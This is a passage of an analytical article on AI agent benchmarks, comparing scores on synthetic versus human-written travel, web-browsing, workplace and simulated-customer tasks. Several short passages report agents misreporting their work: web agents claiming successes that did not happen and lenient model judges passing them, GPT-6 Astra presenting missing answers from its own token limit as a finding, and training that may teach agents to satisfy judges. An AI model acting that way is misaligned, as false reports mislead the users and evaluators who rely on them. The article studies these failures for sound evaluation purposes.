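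A developer could weight failures by severity as well as by frequency, but would need someone to judge how severe each failure is. *Work Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents for professional tasks, describes scores that weight tasks by importance, working time or price, and asks evaluators to state where the weights come from. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal (2026)* weights office tasks by the time people needed for them or by an estimated price. The agents it tested did worse on tasks that took people longer, and an unweighted average hides that decline if most tasks are short.

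Which agent ranks first can also depend on the measure. In the same benchmark, GLM-5.2 had the highest average score, but Qwen3.7-Plus scored zero on the fewest tasks (38%). A user who can repair a mediocre result but not a useless one might reasonably prefer Qwen3.7-Plus.

*The Flaw of Averages (2025)* examines whether the overall score of benchmarks in general represents performance in each of their parts. The simplest way to let readers judge is to publish the pass rate and number of tasks for each type next to the average. For rare types, the number of tasks matters as much as the rate, because two passes out of ten are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. An agent that passes all 30 allergy requests in a benchmark could still have a true failure rate of one in ten.

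## Running the same agents on synthetic and user-written requests

ChinaTravel allows a fairly direct comparison between synthetic and user-written requests because both use the same database, tools and marking program. If an agent scores differently on the two, the cause must be the requests, the run conditions, or chance.

### How the agent builds a plan

The database covers 3,413 attractions, 4,655 restaurants and 4,124 hotels in ten cities, with 5,770 trains and 720 flights between them. A plan must include a time for every activity and a route between each pair of places, on foot, by metro or by taxi.

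Shao and colleagues' neuro-symbolic agent first uses a language model to translate the request into constraint code, with up to five rounds of syntax correction. A search program then builds the trip one activity at a time. Fixed rules choose the next kind of activity, such as lunch if it is around noon and the plan has no lunch yet. The language model ranks the available places, and the program tries them in that order. Once the trip is complete, the program runs the constraint code to check it. If the plan fails, the program goes back to an earlier choice and tries the next place on the list.

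The five-minute limit on the search doesn't include the language model's running time. When time runs out, the agent returns the best plan it has found that obeys the sandbox's rules, even if that plan misses some of the user's constraints. If it has found no such plan, it returns nothing. The language model translates the request and ranks the places, and a mistake in either step can make the agent fail.

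### Scores on the four sets

These are the agent's final pass rates with three language models. The small model has seven or eight billion parameters.

| Requests | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy synthetic (300) | 52.6% | 60.6% | 28.3% |
| Medium synthetic | 46.7% | 46.7% | 8.5% |
| Human-written validation set (154) | 37.0% | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Human-written test set (1,000) | 23.3% | 11.3% | 6.4% |

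DeepSeek-V3 scores more than twice as high on the easy synthetic set as on the human-written test set, and GPT-4o scores more than five times as high. In an English version of the benchmark, one model's pass rate also fell, from 49.7% on the easy set to 33.8% on the 154 human-written requests, so the drop isn't limited to Chinese.

However, DeepSeek-V3 also scored 14 points lower on the second human-written set than on the first, a drop almost as large as the 16 points from the easy set to the first. People wrote both sets, so human authorship can't explain the gap between them. The researchers recruited and paid the two groups of writers differently, but nobody has tested whether that affected the scores.

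Some models did not follow the general pattern. Another small model passed 19.6% of the easy requests and 18.8% of the 154 human-written ones. With so few requests, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about eight points higher on the easy set to about seven points higher on the human-written one, so it may have dropped moderately or not at all.

The small model in the table did much better on the 154 human-written requests than on the medium synthetic ones. I would be cautious about concluding from this that the synthetic set understates capability, although it looks that way.

 

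On the medium set, the agent delivered a plan for 53.3% of requests, but a plan that obeyed all the sandbox's rules for only 16.0%. On the human-written set, the figures were 42.8% and 42.2%. The search should enforce these rules whatever the user asks for, so the difference between the sets may well come from the software or its settings.

### Agents without a search program

Shao and colleagues also tested agents in which the language model does all the planning. With ReAct and one worked example, DeepSeek-V3 passed about 5% of the easy requests and 2.6% of the 154 human-written ones, while GPT-4o passed none in either set. GPT-4o's plans met all the user's constraints on 70.6% of easy requests, but every plan broke at least one of the sandbox's rules. Each GPT-4o attempt cost $2.43 on average, compared with $0.31 for the neuro-symbolic agent using the same model.

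When an agent scores zero on both sets, we can't tell which is harder. These results are also old, since DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models handle many of the basics well. In *Trip+* (2026), a different travel benchmark, valid plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, between 0.81 and 0.84 on restaurants, transport and attractions, and 0.39 on comfort and pace. Those figures leave out invalid plans, so they aren't pass rates, but they make it unlikely that the strongest current models would still score near zero on ChinaTravel.

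In newer results on ChinaTravel, Yuan and colleagues' agent, Behavior Forest, passed 85% of easy requests, 77.8% of medium requests and 69% of human-written ones. The newest language model in their study is DeepSeek-V3, which the original agent also used, so most of the improvement over that agent probably came from the design. The drop from the easy set to the human-written one is 16 points, the same as for the original agent with DeepSeek-V3, but it is now a smaller share of the score.

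Yuan and colleagues also reran the original agent. It passed 61.7% of easy requests, 66.0% of medium ones and 41.6% of human-written ones. The medium result is 19 points above the published one, a larger difference than the drop the experiment was meant to measure. A comparison between synthetic and human-written requests is therefore reliable only if the same team runs both sets with the same settings.

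### What happens when the translation is perfect

To find out how much the agent loses by misreading requests, Shao and colleagues gave it the annotators' constraint code instead of letting it write its own. This condition is called oracle translation. The language model still ranks the places, and the search still has five minutes. With DeepSeek-V3, the pass rates were:

| Requests | Agent's own translation | Oracle translation | Ratio |
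|---|---|---|---|
| Easy synthetic | 52.6% | 74.0% | 71% |
| Medium synthetic | 46.7% | 54.0% | 86% |
| Human-written (154) | 37.0% | 45.4% | 81% |
| Human-written (1,000) | 23.3% | 31.6% | 74% |

The ratio is the share of potential passes that the agent keeps when it has to translate the requests itself. It is 74% on the human-written test set and 71% on the easy synthetic set. If bad translation explained the low scores on human-written requests, the ratio should be much lower for them than for synthetic ones.

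From the easy set to the human-written test set, the score falls by 56% in relative terms with the agent's own translation and by 57% with perfect (oracle) translation. From the medium set to the test set, it falls by 50% and 41%, respectively. Perfect translation therefore doesn't reduce the relative fall from the easy set, and it modestly reduces the fall from the medium set.

Shao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that translation is the main bottleneck, because scores rise when the agent gets the correct code. By that comparison, perfect translation alone would raise this agent's score on the human-written test set by 8.3 points. Since the agent fails 76.7% of those requests, correct code would fix about one failure in nine, compared with almost half of the failures on the easy set.

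But translation errors lower an agent's score less when its search is weak. Suppose an agent translates half of all requests correctly, and its search succeeds on 30% of those. Perfect translation would raise its score from 15% to 30%. If the search succeeded on 90%, the same improvement in translation would raise the score from 45% to 90%. Shao and colleagues could therefore be right that translation will be the main obstacle for agents with a better search, even though it explains little of the drop in score for the agents they tested.

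The ratio probably also makes translation look better than it is. For example, a plan may include local food even if the agent forgot that the user wanted it. The low match rates for unfamiliar code structures, though flawed, also suggest that translation is worse than the ratio implies.

The results also depend on the language model. GPT-4o's score fell 54% from the easy set to the 154 human-written requests when it translated the requests into code itself, and 35% when it was given the correct code, so translation explains a substantial part of the drop. After the rounds of syntax correction, GPT-4o wrote about two fewer constraints per request than DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that it left out more of what users wanted. On the 1,000 test requests, however, the correct code raised GPT-4o's score only from 11.3% to 12.8%.

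Behavior Forest partially shows what happens when an agent almost always delivers a plan, as it did for 96.7% of the human-written requests. Its plans obeyed all the sandbox's rules on 88.3% of easy requests and 80.0% of human-written ones. Another 3.4% of easy requests and 11.1% of human-written ones failed only because the plan missed something the user had asked for. So about half of the 16-point drop came from the sandbox's rules and half from users' constraints. Misreading requests could explain some of the drop from users' constraints, but so could the larger number of constraints in the human-written requests.

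### Why the search fails more often

With its own translations, the DeepSeek agent delivered a plan for 75.3% of easy requests and 51.9% of the 154 human-written ones. About 70% of the delivered plans passed in both cases, so the whole drop between these sets comes from requests for which the agent delivered nothing. On the 1,000 test requests, the delivery rate and the share of delivered plans that passed were lower than on either of these sets.

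Longer trips may be one reason. Shao and colleagues print 14 synthetic requests next to examples from TravelPlanner, and none is for more than three days. Two of the six human-written requests printed with them are for four or five days. Each extra day adds meals, attractions and journeys, so the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Human-written requests also tend to have more constraints, which rule out more of the plans that the search tries. Some human-written requests, unlike the synthetic ones, may have no solution.

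The ranking of places has an even more surprising effect. Shao and colleagues replaced the language model's ranking with a random order and left the rest of the agent unchanged:

| Ranking of places | Translation | Easy synthetic | Human-written (154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | agent's own | 52.6% | 37.0% |
| Random | agent's own | 25.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | oracle | 74.0% | 45.4% |
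| Random | oracle | 30.3% | 38.3% |

With a random order, the agent scored six to eight points higher on the human-written requests than on the easy synthetic ones. That lead could be chance, but the easy set's large advantage clearly disappeared. This may be because many synthetic requests depend on finding a particular place or hotel feature. A language model can put the right place at the top of the list, while an agent searching in random order may not reach it within five minutes.

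A synthetic set therefore overstates different agents' capability by different amounts, so a developer can't correct one agent's score by subtracting the drop measured for another.

### Working out what the user means

Part of translation is working out which entry in the database a user has in mind. A request for local food means Benbang cuisine in Shanghai but Beijing cuisine in Beijing. Shao and colleagues call this intent grounding. To test it separately, they took the correct constraint code, replaced the names and types of places with a placeholder, and asked language models to fill them in from the request, so the models didn't have to write any code.

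In ChinaTravel's human-written test set, 78.4% of the constraint statements needed some inference from context, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner. When the answer had to be inferred, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 94% to 76% and GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 53%. The 94% and 79% figures are probably for ChinaTravel statements whose answer appears in the request, since both models scored above 90% on TravelPlanner.

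If those accuracies held for both benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 would correctly fill in 93% of statements with TravelPlanner's mix and 80% with ChinaTravel's. The difference is large because a request can contain several such statements, and one error can spoil the plan.

However, the test compares two different benchmarks rather than human-written and synthetic requests from the same benchmark. When Shao and colleagues generated ChinaTravel's synthetic requests, they encouraged the model to write "try local food" instead of naming the cuisine. Some of the synthetic requests therefore need inference too, but the researchers don't report how many. This could be one reason the agent didn't lose a larger share of its passes to translation on the human-written test set than on the easy synthetic set.

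TravelPlanner hardly tests translation. *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, found that GPT-4o extracted the benchmark's constraints with 99.89% accuracy and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with 99.78%. Both models made errors on a request for rooms that were "neither shared nor subject to visitor restrictions" and also private.

Even a model that understands a request perfectly can fail to pick the options that satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues gave the same models lists of lodgings and template requests with only two conditions, a room type and a house rule, and asked them to pick every lodging that met both. GPT-4o picked exactly the right set in 9% of cases, or 18% when it also received the constraints in explicit form. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 10% and 24%. The neuro-symbolic agent avoids this problem by checking the conditions with code.

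### From 91.7% to 1.29%

TTG had the largest gap between the two kinds of request. It turns a travel request into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them all. TTG passed 91.7% of TravelPlanner's validation requests but only 1.29% (two) of ChinaTravel's 154 human-written ones.

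Most of this 90-point gap is between two synthetic sets. TTG passed only 8.66% of ChinaTravel's easy synthetic requests, which accounts for about 83 of the points. Only the other seven separate synthetic from human-written requests within ChinaTravel. TTG had the correct constraints in both ChinaTravel tests, so misreading the requests can't explain either result.

The main cause seems to be the size of the planning problem. TravelPlanner requires a list of activities for each day, while ChinaTravel requires a timetable with routes between places. In TTG, the number of equations and inequalities grows roughly with $N^3T$, where $N$ is the number of places and $T$ the number of time slots, so doubling the number of places makes the problem about eight times as large. The full database would have produced more than ten billion equations and inequalities.

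To make the problem manageable, Shao and colleagues had a language model choose 22 places for each request and divided the day into one-hour slots. A two-day trip still produced about 600,000 equations and inequalities. The solver took a little over a second on average on TravelPlanner. On ChinaTravel, it found a solution within 15 minutes for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

The language model may have changed as well. Shao and colleagues list the 91.7% result under DeepSeek-V3, while Zhang and colleagues list it under GPT-4o. The comparison is good evidence that a method can work on a small planning problem and fail on a large one, which matters when choosing an agent, but it provides almost no evidence about whether results depend on who wrote the requests.

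### A cleaner comparison

A better experiment would start with human-written requests and change one feature at a time until they resemble the template. A researcher could take 300 requests from ChinaTravel for which a long search has found at least one valid plan, then write four more versions of each:

| Version | Wording | Kinds of constraint | Number of constraints | Trip length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
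| A | user | user | user | user |
| B | model | user | user | user |
| C | model | template | user | user |
| D | model | template | template | user |
| E | model | template | template | template |

For version B, a language model would write a new request from the annotators' code, and a person would check that it had kept every condition. Version C would replace unusual constraints with ones from the template's menu but keep the number of constraints the same. Version D would change the number of constraints, and version E would change the length of the trip. Each version differs from the previous one in a single feature, so the difference between their scores estimates the effect of that feature.

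The new constraints in version C should be about as hard to satisfy as the original ones. Otherwise, a generous budget could make the template look easier than it is. One way to check is to generate many plans that obey the sandbox's rules and count how many also meet each set of user constraints. If 2% meet the original constraints, about 2% should meet the new ones.

The researcher would run every version in the same sandbox, with the same agent, model version, computer and time limit, once with the agent's own translation and once with oracle translation. Versions A and B have identical constraint code, so under oracle translation they should get nearly the same score. A large difference would mean the wording affects how the model ranks places. The agent's prompts should contain either no examples from the two sources or equal numbers from each. Shao and colleagues developed their baseline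 agent on synthetic requests before they collected any from people, which may have given the synthetic sets an advantage.

The effects may depend on the order of the changes. Unusual wording might do little harm when a request has two constraints but a lot when it has eight. Asking people to reword the requests in version D would show whether wording has the same effect on simple requests as on complicated ones.

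Comparing versions of the same requests also makes the results more precise. If two versions lead to different outcomes on 20% of the 300 requests, the difference between their pass rates has a margin of error of about five points. With two unrelated sets of 300 requests and pass rates around 40%, the margin would be about eight points.

Finally, the researcher could rerun the requests that got no plan and give the search an hour instead of five minutes. All 300 requests have a solution, so no plan is missing because the request was impossible. If the search then finds most of the missing plans under oracle translation, the low scores on human-written requests were largely due to too little computing time.

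## Repeating the comparison for web tasks and paid work

ChinaTravel's synthetic and human-written requests share a database and a grading program. Comparisons in other fields are less controlled, because the tasks, the setting and the grader usually change together. The clearest example involves web agents, which use a browser to look things up, fill in forms or shop.

By early 2025, OpenAI and the makers of the open-source agent Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, the most widely used benchmark of tasks on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) then tested six agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's agent, Operator, completed 61.3% of the 300 tasks, and Browser Use completed 30.0%. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, completed 30.7%.

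WebVoyager starts with modified tasks from an older dataset, Mind2Web, and adds others generated by a language model, all on 15 websites. Online-Mind2Web takes most of its tasks more directly from Mind2Web and covers 136 websites. The model-written tasks may not explain the whole 25 to 60 point gap in scores, because the benchmarks also differ in several other ways.

### The shortcut test

Xue and colleagues noticed that many WebVoyager tasks needed little use of the website itself. To measure this, they built a deliberately weak agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It never sets a filter or fills in a form on the site.

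| Tasks | Number sampled | Solved by the search agent |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 100 | 51% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 22% |
| – easy | 33 | nearly 50% |
| – medium | 34 | 18% |
| – hard | 33 | 3% |

Anyone can run the same test on another benchmark:

1. Draw about 100 tasks at random, with each website or difficulty level at its usual share of the benchmark.
2. Build the weakest agent that might plausibly succeed, and give it no other abilities.
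3. Have people mark its answers, because an automatic grader may accept a confident guess.
4. Report the share it solves, in total and by difficulty.
5. Report the full agents' scores separately for the tasks that the weak agent solved and those it didn't.

The fifth step goes beyond what Xue and colleagues report, but it is the most useful one for interpreting a score. Without it, we can still calculate limits. If the weak agent solves a share $h$ of the tasks and a full agent scores $S$, the full agent's pass rate $r$ on the remaining tasks satisfies:

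$$\frac{S-h}{1-h} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{S}{1-h}\right)$$

An agent that scores 90% on WebVoyager, roughly what Browser Use's makers reported, must therefore pass at least 80% of the tasks that the search agent can't solve. On Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use passes only 10% to 38% of such tasks. So if we take the scores at face value, WebVoyager's larger share of searchable tasks can't explain all of Browser Use's drop in score between the two benchmarks. It could explain all of Operator's drop. OpenAI reported 87% on WebVoyager, which puts Operator's pass rate on the tasks that the search agent can't solve at 73% to 100%. That overlaps with its range of 50% to 79% on Online-Mind2Web.

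The samples are small, but the 29-point difference between the two benchmarks has a margin of error of only about 13 points. Xue and colleagues sampled nearly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks from Online-Mind2Web, although the full benchmark has 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks. Reweighting the results to match that mix still gives about 22%.

People often ask questions that Google can answer, so removing them can make a benchmark less representative. For example, *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from forums, social media and video sites, then kept only those that simple retrieval couldn't answer and that required at least one tool. Manus, the best agent tested, solved 35% of the resulting 374 tasks, while people solved 69%. Because the filter deliberately removed easy questions, 35% is probably too low an estimate of how often Manus would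 help the people who post on those sites.

A benchmark can also resist shortcuts and still be narrow. On TravelPlanner, the program that always takes the cheapest option satisfied none of the requests, but the benchmark draws its constraints from a fixed list of five kinds.

### Why the scores fell so far

Task length may matter more than who wrote the tasks. Xue and colleagues classed a task as easy if a person needed up to five steps to complete it, medium if they needed six to ten, and hard if they needed at least eleven. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4%, which is close to the best WebVoyager scores. The search agent also did about as well on the easy tasks as on WebVoyager.

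WebVoyager therefore looks much like the easy part of Online-Mind2Web. If so, the problem is that the model generated short tasks, and a developer could ask it for longer ones. These results don't show that human-written tasks are harder than model-written tasks of the same length.

Task length can't explain Browser Use's score, though. The averages that Xue and colleagues report imply that the four weaker agents completed about 55% of the easy tasks, far below the nearly 90% reported for Browser Use on WebVoyager. The grader is a likely cause of the gap, since the WebVoyager score came from the benchmark's automatic judge, a language model that evaluates screenshots and the agent's final answer.

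When Xue and colleagues ran this judge with GPT-4o on Browser Use's Online-Mind2Web attempts, it agreed with human graders only 71.3% of the time. Agents often reported successes that hadn't happened, and the judge often passed those attempts. In the worst case, where every disagreement was a false pass, the judge would have raised Browser Use's score from 30% to 59%. The error rate could differ on WebVoyager's tasks, but a lenient judge and short tasks together could account for most of the 60-point fall.

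Xue and colleagues built a better judge, WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and then decides. Even so, its scores depended heavily on the model inside it:

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

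The agents' attempts are the same in every column, but replacing one judge model with another changes each score by 12 to 14 points. That is about half the apparent drop in Operator's score between the two benchmarks.

The instructions may have lowered the scores too. Xue and colleagues started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google, because they wanted to test navigation. Most users wouldn't care how an agent found the page. But the ban probably lowered Operator's score only slightly. Operator failed only 14 easy tasks, so even if searching had solved all of them, its score would have risen by less than five points. The search agent's results suggest that about 27 of the medium and hard tasks can be solved by searching, which could add at most nine points. A stronger agent might make better use of a search engine than the weak search agent did.

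The number of websites is the hardest cause to isolate. Developers can learn the quirks of each site when a benchmark covers 15 of them, but this is harder with Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 sites with about two tasks each. Some sites are also harder to use than others. To separate the effect of the sites from the effect of who wrote the tasks, a researcher could have a model write tasks for the same 136 sites, match them in length to the human-written ones, and run both sets under the controlled conditions described for travel requests.

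In the study, wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures, and Operator often overlooked price or date ranges. This suggests that adding such constraints to a task would make failure more likely, as in travel planning. However, Xue and colleagues don't report how many constraints each task has, so we can't compare the two benchmarks on that.

WebJudge also judges filters very strictly. If a task asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the attempt fails, although a shopper might be happy with what it found. But an attempt can pass even when the site has no matching items, as long as the agent searched correctly. A pass is good evidence that the agent can operate the site, but weaker evidence that the user would have been satisfied.

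### Where the "real" tasks came from

Xue and colleagues describe their tasks as coming from real-world users, which is only partly true. The 300 tasks have four origins:

| Origin | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mind2Web tasks | 167 | 56% |
| Mind2Web tasks that the team rewrote | 24 | 8% |
| Mind2Web-Live, itself adapted from Mind2Web | 34 | 11% |
| New tasks that the team wrote | 75 | 25% |

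The dataset's developers asked crowd workers to write the original tasks, which makes the tasks closer to ChinaTravel's questionnaire responses than to the logged requests in TravelBench. The team wrote the 75 new tasks for popular websites and tried to follow the same principles, but researchers writing a test for agents may well have different things in mind from people who want something done.

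The selection also gives unusual tasks extra weight, as in TravelBench, because Xue and colleagues chose the 167 original tasks to be as different from one another as possible. They dropped ambiguous tasks and websites that block automated visitors. Both exclusions make the test easier than real use, where people write vague requests and need things from sites that try to keep bots out.

Operator's 61% is a better measure of multi-step browsing than its WebVoyager score, mainly because the tasks are longer and people graded the results. But it isn't an estimate of Operator's success rate with its own users in 2025, who may have asked for simpler or much harder tasks.

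### Scores at the end of 2026

Newer agents score higher on both benchmarks, but the gap between them hasn't closed. In December 2026, the research institute Ai2 released a family of open web agents, which Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, presents as able to handle long browsing tasks. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) lists results for the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, and for some rivals:

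| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb 2 27B | 94.2% | 75.3% | 18.9 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 95.4% | 70.7% | 24.7 points |

Operator's scores on the two benchmarks differed by about 26 points. The gap has narrowed partly because WebVoyager scores can't rise much above 95%. Measured by failure rates, the gap has grown, since MolmoWeb 2 fails about four times as often on Online-Mind2Web as on WebVoyager, while Operator failed about three times as often. The model with the higher WebVoyager score has the lower Online-Mind2Web score, so WebVoyager is now of little use for choosing between the two models.

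These scores aren't strictly comparable with Operator's 61.3%, because a GPT-6 Luna judge graded the new Online-Mind2Web runs and people graded the old ones. The smallest MolmoWeb 2, with four billion parameters, scored 60.3%, but it could be noticeably better or worse than Operator, given how much the choice of judge changed the earlier scores. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 65.8%, is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the current record may be higher than 75.3%.

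MolmoWeb 2 also learned by trying tasks on live websites while a model judged each attempt. This training could teach an agent to browse better, to satisfy model judges, or both. Having people grade a sample of runs would help distinguish these effects.

A third benchmark, Odysseys, has more complex browsing tasks, and the same 27-billion-parameter model fully completed 46.0% of them. Its success rate as a web agent is 94%, 75% or 46%, depending on which tasks the developers chose.

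### Tasks taken from work

Another way to avoid invented tasks is to use jobs that people already do for pay. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff marked the results against a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

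In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average, but none of the work was good enough to accept without changes. TravelPlanner had the same pattern, where an agent could meet most of the individual checks and still fail nearly every request.

One failure shows why the missing 35% matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the rest of it was.

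Epoch's selection of tasks also lowers the score a little. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for tracking what is still difficult, but a score on the remaining tasks understates how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round, again with six models but newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, and neither met the employee standard.

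Two models can get similar scores on an index while being good at different things. Lee found this with the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. An organisation that mostly needs software would get a better forecast from the software engineering scores.

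The 17-point gap is somewhat uncertain because Epoch's tasks are few. If the November round had 11 tasks, like the October one, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the margin of error would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. The gap is probably real, but another 11 tasks from the same office could produce a much smaller one.

Tasks from other workplaces can even reverse the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and law. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, deliberately left out others such as government and real estate, and criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. Both approaches are defensible, but they measure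 different things, and neither ranking is enough for a travel agency to decide which model to buy.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, all paid for by clients. Graders compare the agent's result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

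Scores on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so a low score on real work can go out of date very quickly. Much of the gap between ordinary benchmarks and the index has since closed, though in late 2025 someone could have cited it as proof that ordinary benchmarks were almost no guide to performance on paid work. An agent that scores 41% could already be useful to a client who can check the results.

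Epoch's combined index ranked models more accurately here than it did on Epoch's own tasks. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on the index, and the two also tie on freelance projects. Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and it also leads on freelance projects. A benchmark made of artificial tasks can therefore rank models correctly for real work but still poorly predict how many jobs they will complete.

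All of this is evidence about the selection of tasks. It is little evidence of how constraints are distributed within them, because a freelance project differs from an exam question in length, files, required skills and how people judge the result. Nobody has published a count of the constraints in these projects or built a templated version of them. To test whether combinations of constraints matter here too, a researcher could list the conditions in each client's brief, remove some or replace them with more common ones, and have the same agents do both versions of the job.

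## Testing requirements that users reveal during a conversation

TravelPlanner's generator puts every constraint in the opening message, and ChinaTravel's questionnaire asked people to do the same. This is artificial, because people often work out what they want as they go. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a payment card as a JPG image and, several versions later, told the agent to remove some stars. The user couldn't have included that requirement in the opening request, because the card and its stars didn't exist yet.

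Users also change requirements they have already stated. The travel benchmark *Trip+* represents this as a set of constraints that changes with each message. If $H_t$ is the set in force after message $t$, $A_t$ the constraints that the message adds and $R_t$ those it cancels, then:

$$H_t = (H_{t-1} \cup A_t) \setminus R_t$$

Suppose a traveller with a 3,000-yuan budget asks for a hotel near the station, then writes that a friend is coming and they can spend 5,000 yuan. The message changes the budget and the party size, but the hotel must still be near the station. An agent can fail by missing the change or by dropping the location requirement. *Trip+* tests for both failures with 570 user messages in 153 conversations. However, a program chooses the changes from four general patterns before a model puts them into words, so the way users' needs develop is templated too.

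According to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), developers often give coding agents short, incomplete instructions at first, then correct them after reviewing their changes. In the *SWE-chat* (2026) sessions, users pushed back in nearly half of all turns.

Testing an agent in conversation requires someone to play the user. People are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a user simulator, which is a language model told what to ask for. TravelBench does this in its multi-turn subset. Scores from simulated conversations depend on how closely the simulator behaves like a real user.

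### People and simulators on the same tasks

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. A written instruction tells a language model which customer to play, such as someone returning an air purifier. The agent looks up records, follows the company's policies and changes the database. It passes if the final database matches the expected one and its replies contain any information the customer needed.

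In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations.

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. The averages show similar differences:

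| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tend to give more information up front. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in the first two messages, compared with 32% for people. This makes the task easier for the agent, which has less to ask about and less to remember.

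Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found that simulators push back less than real users. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, one person answered bluntly and twice repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o, simulating a user, apologised and moved on to another request. The evidence for this difference is weaker because the researchers counted accusing or frustrated words in all messages, not just in replies to an agent's mistake.

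### How much simulators inflate success

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, a difference of 14 points. It failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the most favourable simulator. But 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so simulators typically inflate the score by less.

To calculate a simulator's calibration error, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. They found the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. The difference in overall success can't be larger than this average. The median calibration error of the 27 general-purpose simulators is 0.123, so at least half of them changed overall success by no more than about 12 percentage points. Separate groups of people differ by about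 8 points on the same measure, so chance probably explains part of the error.

Some simulators lowered the score instead of inflating it. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or play a role than it did with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions. If they are right, the lower scores came from a different flaw in the simulation, not from greater realism.

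The human figure is also imperfect because the participants were acting too. Someone might misread an instruction about an imaginary order but not make that mistake with their own order. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people played the role badly. This removed careless participants, but it could also have removed some of the confusion that real customers show.

A customer may be dissatisfied even when the agent leaves the database correct. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as passes had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither judgement is clearly right, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

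*ARGUS* (2026) reports that 48.1% to 60.6% of the agent's successes with the simulators used for comparison came from conversations in which the simulator broke its rules, for example by giving away key information early. The agent might have succeeded in some of these conversations anyway, so the percentages don't measure how much the scores were inflated.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI):

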